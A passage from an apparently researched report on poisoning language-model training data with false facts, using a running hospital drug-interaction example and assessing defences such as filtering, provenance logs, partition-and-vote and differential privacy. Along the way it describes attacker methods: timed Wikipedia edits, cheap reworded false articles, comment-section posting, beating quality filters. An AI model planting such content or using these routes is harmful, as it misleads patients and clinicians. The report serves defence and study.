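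Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that planted facts affected similar tasks in an 8-billion-parameter model, including debugging where the right fix depended on the false fact. They also found that training on a single false fact made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones.

These effects look much stronger than those in the capital-city game. A likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues used varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, which explained the false fact and its consequences, whereas Tian and Rizoiu repeated a few sentence templates. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was important for getting a model to use a fact elsewhere. An attacker could also write varied documents, but Slocum and colleagues used 40,000, which is 160 times the number that planted a backdoor in the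 experiment described earlier.

Poisoning may lead a model to make a harmful choice without teaching it a false fact. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, which can change a recommendation even if every statement in it is true.

Even without poisoning, an agent's actions can get worse while its reports stay correct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 161 moments when an agent's preferred action changed from the best available to a worse one. In 66 of them, all six of the agent's reports about the current situation were still correct.

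Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a closer connection between belief and behavior in stronger models. They asked for 16 different judgments or decisions about each case, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. Their predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of comparisons correctly for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. If the same is true of planted facts, direct questions may reveal more about a strong model than about the small ones in Tian and Rizoiu's game. This would do little to improve a filter, which has only the answer to one request and can't compare it with 15 others.

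### Planted facts in multi-step reasoning

Many medical decisions combine several facts, so it matters whether a model can connect a planted fact to others it knows. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who a character's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models recalled each fact and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They often succeeded without writing out the steps if one fact was invented and the other was learned in pretraining. A model taught a falsehood about drugs A and B would likewise have learned real medical facts related to it in pretraining.

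New facts still seem harder for models to use than old ones. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) changed facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then asked questions that required one further step, such as who led a person's country after that person's citizenship had been changed. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but used them correctly in only about 30% of the two-step questions, compared with 51% to 54% when they relied on their original knowledge.

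Shi traced the failure to the model's middle layers, which still used the old country for the next step. A different training method, which made the model represent the new fact more like its existing knowledge, raised the score to between 62% and 71%. Tests that use ordinary fine-tuning may therefore underestimate the effect of a falsehood learned in pretraining, especially if the model never learned the correct version.

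Models whose weights were edited directly also repeated false facts more often than they applied them. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one editing method to insert false facts into three models, which then gave the false answers 87–99% of the time. On related questions, the share of answers consistent with the false facts rose from 22–26% to 54–58%.

Written reasoning can make a false belief both more influential and easier to catch. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models for the currency used in a country's capital. For Chile, one model correctly said the peso when it gave only the answer, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions, the models gave the planted city's currency or other attribute 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered immediately. Only four questions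 met the researchers' strict conditions for a fair test, but all four showed the same pattern. A filter that checked the first step could have caught the false capital before it affected the answer.

Stronger models can skip more of those written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without writing any reasoning. Opus 4, an older model, correctly answered 31% and 7%. Those questions used true facts the models had already learned. If false facts learned in pretraining combine as easily, a filter will have fewer written premises to check as models improve.

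## Keeping false content out of the training data

Keeping the false pages about drugs A and B out of the training data makes the hospital's assistant much less likely to put both drugs in a discharge plan, and nobody has to spot the error afterwards. A developer has several chances to keep such pages out before training starts. But most of the available methods detect tampering or remove badly written text, and few test whether a sentence is true.

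### Choosing and weighting sources

The simplest defence is to collect text only from trustworthy sources. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends doing this as far as possible. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI wrote this guidance with agencies in the UK, Australia and New Zealand.

A developer who followed this advice strictly would probably never have collected the false pages, but there isn't enough authoritative text to train a large model. The 6.2 million Wikipedia documents in the *Deep Ignorance* training data came to 3.7 billion tokens. The large model in NIST's example may need 11 trillion, about 3,000 times as many.

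Developers use the open web and give better sources extra weight, often late in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, general web pages supplied the first 500 billion tokens but only half of the last 50 billion. Academic papers made up 23% of that last stage and Wikipedia 7%.

Giving good sources extra weight dilutes falsehoods from the rest of the web, but it also increases the damage if someone corrupts a good source. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. Those articles would supply about 0.5% of the tokens in that last stage (0.065 × 0.074), though most of their text would still be accurate, since an edit usually changes only a passage. A site's good reputation also doesn't extend to readers' comments under its articles, which can end up in the training data too.

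### Fixing the contents of a dataset

Even a well-chosen page can change between the day someone adds it to a dataset and the day a developer downloads it. Cryptographic hashes reveal such changes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the code. Developers recompute the hash of each item they download and discard any item whose hash differs from the one published with the dataset.

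Hashes stop an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces its contents, as long as people check their downloads against them. Carlini and colleagues found two image datasets that already came with hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download programs verified them. They added an optional check to another program, which accounted for 75% of the requests to the lapsed domains they had bought.

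Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, so a developer might prefer a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to similar images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the expected code.

For a new crawl of the web, there is no earlier trusted version to compare with. And if the false page about drugs A and B was already online when someone chose it for the training data, a matching hash confirms only that the page hasn't changed since.

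### Shuffling or delaying snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies for false edits that attackers time to get into Wikipedia's snapshots.

One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a false edit would still be there at the moment of copying only about 10% of the time (2.5 / 24). At present, an attacker can predict that moment to within about an hour, and about 32% of reversions take longer than that. Very roughly, then, shuffling would cut an attacker's success rate by two thirds. (The 6.5% estimate is lower than either figure because the researchers made deliberately cautious assumptions about how well an attacker could time an edit.)

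The other remedy is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that survives would fall from half to a tenth.

Neither remedy helps if editors don't recognise the falsehood. A plausible sentence about a rare drug interaction could stay for months in an article that few people read. An attacker can look for such articles or choose a language edition with few editors. Someone with many accounts could also keep restoring a false edit. Most web pages outside Wikipedia have no community of editors to correct them.

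### Removing duplicates

Web datasets contain many copies of the same text, and developers often remove all but one. This reduces the influence of an attacker who publishes the same false page on thousands of sites. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend methods that also find near-copies, which differ only in details such as formatting or abbreviations.

A check that compares whole documents would miss one false comment posted under thousands of different articles, because the pages around it differ. Rewording false content is also cheap, since Alber and colleagues' 2,000 false articles cost only $5 to produce.

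Removing duplicates could even help the attacker. If hundreds of pharmacies published the same official warning about drugs A and B, and the attacker worded each false page differently, the developer would keep one copy of the warning and all of the false pages. The falsehood would then make up a larger share of the pages about these drugs.

### Quality filters and unusual text

Next come the quality filters, which remove a lot of spam and gibberish, and with it some crude attempts at poisoning.

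Quality filters do little against a well-written falsehood because they assess how a text is written rather than whether it is true. "Taking drug A with drug B is safe" and "Taking drug A with drug B is dangerous" differ by one word. Both are clear, grammatical and informative, so a classifier that rewards those qualities should score them almost equally, and identifying the false one would require knowledge of pharmacology.

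In Graf and colleagues' test, such filters kept poisoned pages nearly as often as the originals. An attacker can also use a language model to polish the false pages. The filters may also reject a nurse's correct warning if it appears in a badly spelled forum post.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend removing statistically unusual examples. This should work against the strange strings of characters that some backdoors use as triggers. One measure of unusualness is the loss, a number computed during training that is higher when the model predicts the text badly. Earlier researchers suggested discarding high-loss examples, on the theory that a model learns its ordinary task faster than it learns the poison.

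In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested loss-based filtering on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of which taught a model to refuse harmless requests about chosen topics. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. The remaining 5,000 examples included 52 poisoned ones, so the poison rate rose slightly, to 1.04%.

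The researchers attribute this to the model having already learned to refuse harmful requests, so it didn't assign a low probability to a few more refusals. False facts could be different, because a model that has learned that Paris is in France should assign a low probability to a sentence placing it in Spain. But the filter can catch a false fact this way only if the model has already learned the right answer, which it may not have done for a rare pair of drugs. In that case the model would give the true warning as low a probability as the false claim, and the filter might discard both.

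Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that 11 data-level defences did not stop one form of poisoning in fine-tuning data. They recommend also auditing the trained model, although the audits they tried detected the poisoning only some of the time.

### Removing a whole topic

There is good evidence that filtering out an entire subject can shape what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to build models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. The researchers used a language model to collect 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, then searched about 410 million documents for them.

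The strictest version of the filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining, or about 35 million. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage and restored those it labelled harmless.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. In one test the model saw the four options. In the other it didn't, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each answer:

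| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Filtered by word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Filtered by word list, with a classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The higher scores with the options shown may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability.

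The researchers next tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

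This shows that choices about pretraining data can have lasting effects, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep false content out. But a false claim may be easier to put back than the many facts, from many papers, needed to pass a broad biology exam, because a poisoner may need to teach the model only one fact.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tone or a willingness to comply from almost any text. A false claim about two drugs is similarly precise, so filtering should work against it. A planted preference for one company's products may be closer to a tendency, so filtering may work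 less well against it.

The researchers also added false biology to the filtered data. They had a language model rewrite biology papers in two versions, one with plausible errors and one with absurd ones. They then mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. They found no convincing evidence that this suppressed the knowledge further, and some of the models' scores on hazardous biology went up. They suspect the errors were too scattered to form a coherent false belief. An attacker probably needs many documents that support the same falsehood, as in the experiments that successfully planted a single fact.

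### Removing only the false claims

The developer of a medical assistant has to keep training data about drug interactions and remove only the false claims, which is harder than removing the whole topic.

A list of terms can find most pages about viruses, because they contain words that pages about philosophy don't. The researchers' list found 98% of the relevant documents in their test sets. But no such list can separate true pages about a drug interaction from false ones, because both use the same words.

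Removing a topic also removes many harmless documents. Between 42% and 56% of the test documents that the list flagged were harmless, and the share was probably higher on the open web, where hazardous documents are much rarer. The developers of a general assistant may accept that loss, but a medical assistant would lose accurate pages that compete with any false ones that get through.

Missed documents matter more when a filter targets a narrow false claim than when it targets a broad subject. If the filter misses 2% of the documents on a broad subject, the model still learns little about it, but a few hundred missed pages repeating one false claim might be enough to teach the model that claim.

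To remove false claims, a developer has to check the claims on each page, much as an output filter checks an answer. Doing this for every page takes a considerable but not prohibitive amount of computation. *Deep Ignorance* uses a standard estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading takes about two. A checker as large as the model would therefore add about a third to the computation by reading the data once, and more by writing out the claims and searching for evidence. For the reading alone, a checker a tenth of that size would add about 3%, and a developer could reduce this further by first using a list of drug names to pick out the relevant pages.

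Accuracy is the bigger problem. Alber and colleagues' output filter missed 8.1% of harmful passages. If a similar check on training data missed the same share, an attacker who wanted 2,000 false articles to get through would have to write about 25,000, which would cost about $62 at the price in that experiment. Publishing that many where a crawler would find them is harder than writing them, so the check does make the attack more difficult. But an attacker could also test claims against a public database in advance and choose one that the database doesn't cover.

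Mistakenly removing an accurate page from the training data does less harm than mistakenly blocking a good answer to a doctor. Suppose the web has 20 accurate pages about drugs A and B and 10 false ones. A checker that removes 90% of the false pages and 40% of the accurate ones leaves 12 accurate pages and one false page, which improves the ratio from 2:1 to 12:1. An output filter with the same false alarm rate would block 40% of good answers, and a hospital would soon stop using it.

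The checker also has to distinguish pages that assert a claim from pages that mention it for another reason. An article that debunks the false claim about drugs A and B will probably quote it. If the checker discards that article for quoting it, the training data will lack some of the best evidence against the claim.

Where no trusted reference exists, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting a caption for an image only if the two appear together on many websites. Carlini and colleagues proposed this earlier. An attacker would have to corrupt many sites instead of one, but comment sections let a single person post on thousands. Requiring agreement could also remove true facts about rare diseases or new drugs, which may appear on only a few sites. The developer would also need to count only independent sources, since many sites can copy the same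 mistake.

A hospital might be able to avoid the problem by combining topic removal with a retrieval store. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained a relevant abstract. That is a weakness in a safeguard against weapons, but it could be useful in medicine. A developer could remove most pages on drug interactions from the training data and let the model look up interactions in a database that pharmacists maintain. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and supplied the right passage, so it doesn't show that an assistant would search for an interaction while writing a discharge plan. It also implies that clean training data won't protect a model from a false page in its retrieval store.

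### Recording every change

A developer can also keep a log of where each document came from and what happened to it afterwards. OWASP recommends tools that list a dataset's components, along with version control, which stores each version so that people can compare them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a log that people can add to but not rewrite, with a digital signature from whoever made each change. They advise developers to abort the run and audit the data if the database fails its security check before training.

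Such a log makes it much harder for an employee or an intruder to alter the data without anyone noticing. It doesn't help if a page was already false when it arrived, because the log records the page's history without checking whether its content is true. The agencies similarly say that signed labels showing a file's origin and edits can't establish on their own whether the content is true.

The log becomes more useful once someone discovers an error. If a doctor reports the wrong answer about drugs A and B, the developer can search the stored data for the claim, trace it to its source and check what else came from there. Removing those pages from the dataset helps the next model but not the current one. (Proving to outsiders which data went into a model is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

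### What officials advise and developers disclose

Official guidance is much more specific about protecting data from tampering than about finding falsehoods. NIST recommends publishing and verifying hashes, but warns that detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". It suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm the models can do. The hospital, for example, might require a pharmacist to approve the assistant's discharge plans.

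The NSA, CISA and the FBI tell developers to make every effort to remove malicious and inaccurate data, but say that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for doing this at web scale. They call the task "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish whether it can be trusted. Few hospitals could examine the data themselves, so most would have to depend on a supplier.

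Some of the agencies' advice offers less protection than it appears to. The agencies suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset full of undiscovered poison. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples. They published this in May 2025, a few months before the 250-document experiment, in which extra clean data didn't stop a backdoor. Clean data may still help against false beliefs if it includes accurate text on the same subject.

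The agencies would like model developers to describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that these methods work. *Deep Ignorance* reported in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they tested the results. Developers have released many models since then, and some may now disclose more.

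Those statements were about harmful content, not false content. A filter for weapons-related biology or abusive text would not target a polite, well-written page that calls a dangerous drug combination safe. The review in *Deep Ignorance* cites no developer that reports checking its pretraining data for false claims.

More openness is possible, at least for a research project. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models and code and published its filters' error rates, the share of documents they removed and the computation they required. It withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution. Commercial developers have reasons to disclose less, since a detailed account of a filter could help attackers get past it and competitors copy it. But a developer could publish error rates without publishing the filter. A hospital could then at least ask how many false medical claims the developer had planted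 as a test and how many its filters had caught.

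## Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data

Any filter will let some false pages through, and the developer usually won't know which ones. Some training methods therefore limit how much a small number of poisoned documents can change the model, and a few of them guarantee that limit mathematically.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data into k separate parts, training one model on each part, and taking the answer that gets the most votes from the models. Each example belongs to only one part, so adding or removing an example can change only one model's vote.

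A hash of each example's contents determines which part it goes into. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one extra example would move every later one into a different part and could change all the models.

An attacker who turns one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. The number of added or removed examples that the result can withstand is therefore:

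guaranteed number = ⌊(W − R − t) / 2⌋

Here W is the winner's number of votes and R is the runner-up's. The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models this way and asks each one whether drugs A and B are safe together. If 620 output "no" and 380 output "yes", the guarantee covers (620 − 380) / 2 = 120 poisoned pages if the developer has set ties to go to "no", because those pages could at worst produce a 500–500 tie. Otherwise, it covers 119. Rewording an existing page counts as two changes, because it removes one page and adds another.

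That is fewer than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. To withstand 250, the vote would have to be at least 750 to 250. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can withstand only 500 poisoned pages, a quarter of the 2,000 false articles that Alber and colleagues used.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned page gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote, though most poisoned pages would have much less effect. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. But it doesn't ensure that the answer is true, since most of the models may have learned the same mistake without any poisoning.

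Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images: handwritten digits, small colour photographs in ten categories, and German traffic signs:

| Images | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
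| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More models allow a larger guarantee, but each one has less data to learn from. With digits, which are easy to recognise, the vote made up for most of the individual models' mistakes. With photographs and traffic signs, adding models made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse.

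Splitting the training data this way would weaken a large language model much more. If the 11 trillion tokens in NIST's example were divided among 1,000 models, each would train on 11 billion. At the same ratio of data to weights, each model would have about 520 million weights, fewer than the smallest model in the 250-document experiment.

Rare facts would be the biggest problem. If 20 accurate web pages mention the interaction between drugs A and B, at most 20 of the 1,000 models would be trained on any of those pages, and the answers from at least 980 would be guesses. An attacker with 50 false pages could influence more votes than all the accurate pages.

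### Voting on text

Voting suits classification because the models choose from a short list of answers. A thousand models asked to write a discharge plan would probably write a thousand different ones, and no plan would have more votes than the others.

The models could vote on one token at a time instead, but each token depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) that a guarantee for the tenth token is worthless if an attacker can change the third. The guarantee for a passage is only as strong as that for its weakest token. Voting this way is also slow, because all the models have to vote on one token before any can start on the next.

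Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each. On average, the guarantee covered the first 6.1 tokens of an answer against one poisoned example and half a token against nine. A more elaborate voting system with run-offs raised these figures to 8.1 and 0.8.

Most changes of wording are harmless, so the researchers also calculated how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful answer. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a painkiller for a patient on drug A, and 500 choose drug C, 400 choose drug D and 100 choose the dangerous drug B. Switching 51 votes from C to D would change the winner. For B to win, an attacker would have to switch 234 votes from C and D, leaving B with 334 and the other two with 333 each. The guarantee against a particular harmful answer is therefore much larger,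 but the developer has to specify that answer in advance, and a false claim in ordinary prose can take too many forms to list.

The method worked best when a model had to choose the right software tool for a task. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the typical request, the guarantee held against up to 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training set. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training.

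Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough processors in parallel, the time would fall to about 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the typical guarantee fell to 163 examples.

All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model. If that model had already learned the false claim that drugs A and B were safe together, every copy would probably start with the same error, and the vote for it could be nearly unanimous. The guarantee covers only the data used after pretraining, so it wouldn't apply to false web pages in the pretraining data.

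Voting can work better in practice than its guarantee. With 20 models, the guarantee can cover at most ten poisoned examples, yet voting still helped when the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data. Their attack was meant to insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into answers. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models, but at most 5.7% against the vote.

### Limiting the influence of each example

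Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training example, including a poisoned one, can affect the finished model. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, because a model that would have turned out almost the same without a patient's record can't reveal much about that patient.

The usual method changes each step of training. The training program calculates how each example would adjust the weights, caps the size of that adjustment, and adds random noise to the total. As a result, for any possible outcome of training:

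P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this limit to attackers who change several examples. If δ is zero and the attacker changes k examples, applying the limit k times gives:

P(outcome with the poison) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without it)

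The bound weakens exponentially as k grows. Suppose training on clean data would produce a particular false belief one time in 10,000. The table shows the highest probability that the bound allows after poisoning:

| Poisoned examples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.027% | 0.074% |
| 5 | 0.016% | 1.5% | No useful limit |
| 10 | 0.027% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
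| 50 | 1.5% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 250 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

To keep the probability below 1% against 250 poisoned examples, ε would have to be about 0.018. That is far stricter than the settings researchers have used for language models.

In experiments, differential privacy often protects models better than the bound guarantees. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to classify short texts and planted a backdoor by poisoning 67 of its 67,349 training examples. After ordinary training, the backdoor worked on 98.9% of test inputs, with one attempt per input. Differentially private training cut this to 2.0% at ε = 1 and 3.6% at ε = 8, although the bound gives no useful guarantee at either setting.

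The protection disappeared as the number of poisoned examples grew. At ε = 1, the attack's success rate was 50.2% with 673 poisoned examples and 98.6% with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that capping and noise can suppress the effect of a few unusual examples, but not of thousands that all push the weights in the same direction. Private training also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by up to 7.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and up to 2.0 points at ε = 8.

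Google has applied differential privacy to all of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters and an ε of 2. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies of a sequence count separately. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill more than 400 sequences, so this guarantee would offer no useful protection against them.

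Private pretraining also took a great deal of computation, because it needs very large batches of examples to work well. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, or roughly 53 trillion tokens in total. That is nearly five times as many tokens as in NIST's example, although VaultGemma has about 1/500 as many weights.

### Giving suspicious examples less weight

Robust optimisation tries to identify examples that pull the model in an unusual direction, then removes them or reduces their influence. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) computes how each example would adjust the weights. It finds the direction in which these adjustments vary most, discards the examples whose adjustments lie furthest out along it, and trains the model again.

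Sever kept a spam filter's error rate to 7.4% when 1% of its training data was corrupted. Other methods had error rates between 13.4% and 20.5%, and the rate on clean data was 3%.

Sever guarantees that the trained model will be close to the one clean data would have produced, provided the clean data meets certain statistical assumptions. As Levine and Feizi point out, this doesn't guarantee the answer to any particular question. A model could be very close to the clean one overall and still be wrong about drugs A and B.

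Sever also needs a table with a row for every example and a column for every weight. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, with about 410 million documents and 6.9 billion weights, that table would have nearly 3 × 10^18 entries, so a developer would have to approximate it.

Recent work applies related ideas to the much smaller datasets used in post-training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a method that removes or down-weights the preference pairs that most affect the model. This could also suppress correct data, such as the few examples that teach a model about a rare drug interaction, because they may also have an unusually large effect.

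*Antibody* (2026) gives less weight to fine-tuning examples that conflict with a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In a test with 100 harmful examples, it gave them small weights. The method depends on the model already knowing how to behave, but a model that has never learned about drugs A and B has nothing to compare a false claim about them with.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) offers a guarantee that, for one method of adjusting a model to users' preferences, the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the dataset's size. Quadrupling the data would therefore only double that number.

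### Repairing a model after someone finds the poison

Suppose a doctor reports that the model gave the wrong answer about drugs A and B, and the developer traces the error to a set of false pages. The surest repair is to delete those pages and retrain the model from scratch, which removes their influence completely if the developer has found them all.

For a large model, retraining takes weeks or months and costs as much as the original run. The new model may also differ from the old one in unrelated ways, so the hospital would have to test it again. If the false content was only in the post-training data, the developer could keep the pretrained model and repeat only the post-training.

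Partition and vote would reduce the compute needed to remove a single page, because the developer would have to retrain only one of the 1,000 models. This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of pages to remove grows. If a hash distributed 2,000 false pages at random, about 865 of the models would receive at least one and need retraining.

Unlearning is an attempt to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, using less computation than retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested this on image classifiers with a backdoor that made them choose one particular category out of ten. Full retraining reduced the attack success rate to about 10%, the same as a clean model would score, because a tenth of the test images really belonged to that category.

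The unlearning methods were much less consistent. One made the classifier put every image in the same category. Another preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 images but not when unlearning 5,000.

*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", describes similar problems in a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The unlearning methods in that study often failed to remove the poison's effects, although they were given exactly the poisoned examples to remove. A model may stop reproducing the poisoned text and still behave as the attacker intended, so a developer who checks only whether it repeats the false pages could wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

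Editing changes a single fact in the weights. It is far quicker than retraining, and the developer needs only the correct answer, not the pages that caused the error. But the correction may not carry over to tasks that depend on the fact, as Shi found with two-step questions. After an edit, the hospital's assistant might warn a doctor who asks about drugs A and B, yet still put both in a discharge plan.

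Editing one fact can also introduce errors in related facts, as described earlier, and it corrects only the falsehood someone has noticed. If an attacker planted false claims about 500 drug pairs, correcting one would leave the other 499 in place.

A developer can train a poisoned model further on trusted data without identifying every falsehood. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this defence worked well in some experiments but not in others. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, the retrained model gave the right capital cities again but couldn't use them in decisions.

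### What a guarantee costs

The methods with guarantees limit what a model can learn from a few documents, which also reduces its legitimate knowledge, because many facts appear in only a few. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without it. VaultGemma's developers say that differentially private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

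In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. With no added noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even facts that appeared that often. A limit this strict would stop the model from learning a false claim about drugs A and B that appeared on a few hundred pages, but it would also stop it from learning the correct warning.

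Models trained with differential privacy also tend to make false claims where they lack knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific subjects and checked each claim against the original articles. The originals supported 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and 50.4% of those from Gemma 3, which wasn't. Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning did less harm and didn't noticeably disturb what a model had learned in pretraining.

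The accuracy lost to private fine-tuning varies widely. In experiments by Waheed and colleagues, accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that, at the same ε, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 79.5% to 48.3% on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

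Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture a limit for a dataset of N examples. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. They proved this for several kinds of classification, including one in which every fact is independent and the model can only memorise.

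Knowing how one pair of drugs interacts may not help much to predict how another pair does. Suppose it doesn't help at all, and a dataset has 40 million sentences about 2 million drug pairs, or 20 sentences per pair. A model would need around 2 million random sentences to have a good chance of seeing any particular pair. The most poison that any method could withstand is then on the order of 40 million / 2 million = 20 sentences. A larger dataset would help only if it contained more sentences that describe that pair accurately.

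When facts are related, though, a better learning method can improve both the model and the guarantee. Wang and colleagues gave each model altered copies of its training images, which doubled the guarantee of partition and vote on the colour photographs without reducing accuracy. If future language models can learn more from less data, splitting the data will harm them less.

For now, a hospital that insisted on a guarantee for its whole assistant would get a much weaker model and protection against only a few poisoned passages. A guarantee on a narrow decision, such as whether a pharmacist must review a discharge plan, could be more useful. Voting works well with two possible answers, and the hospital could train the voting models on its own records while leaving the writing to a more capable model. But if the voting models all came from one pretrained model, the guarantee wouldn't cover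 anything false that model had already learned.

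## Testing a finished model by asking it questions

A hospital can have an auditor question a model before doctors use it. The auditor sees only the model's answers or, at most, the probability it gives each possible answer. With these, the auditor can prove that the model is wrong about something they asked, but they have much weaker evidence about everything else.

### Why benchmarks miss a targeted attack

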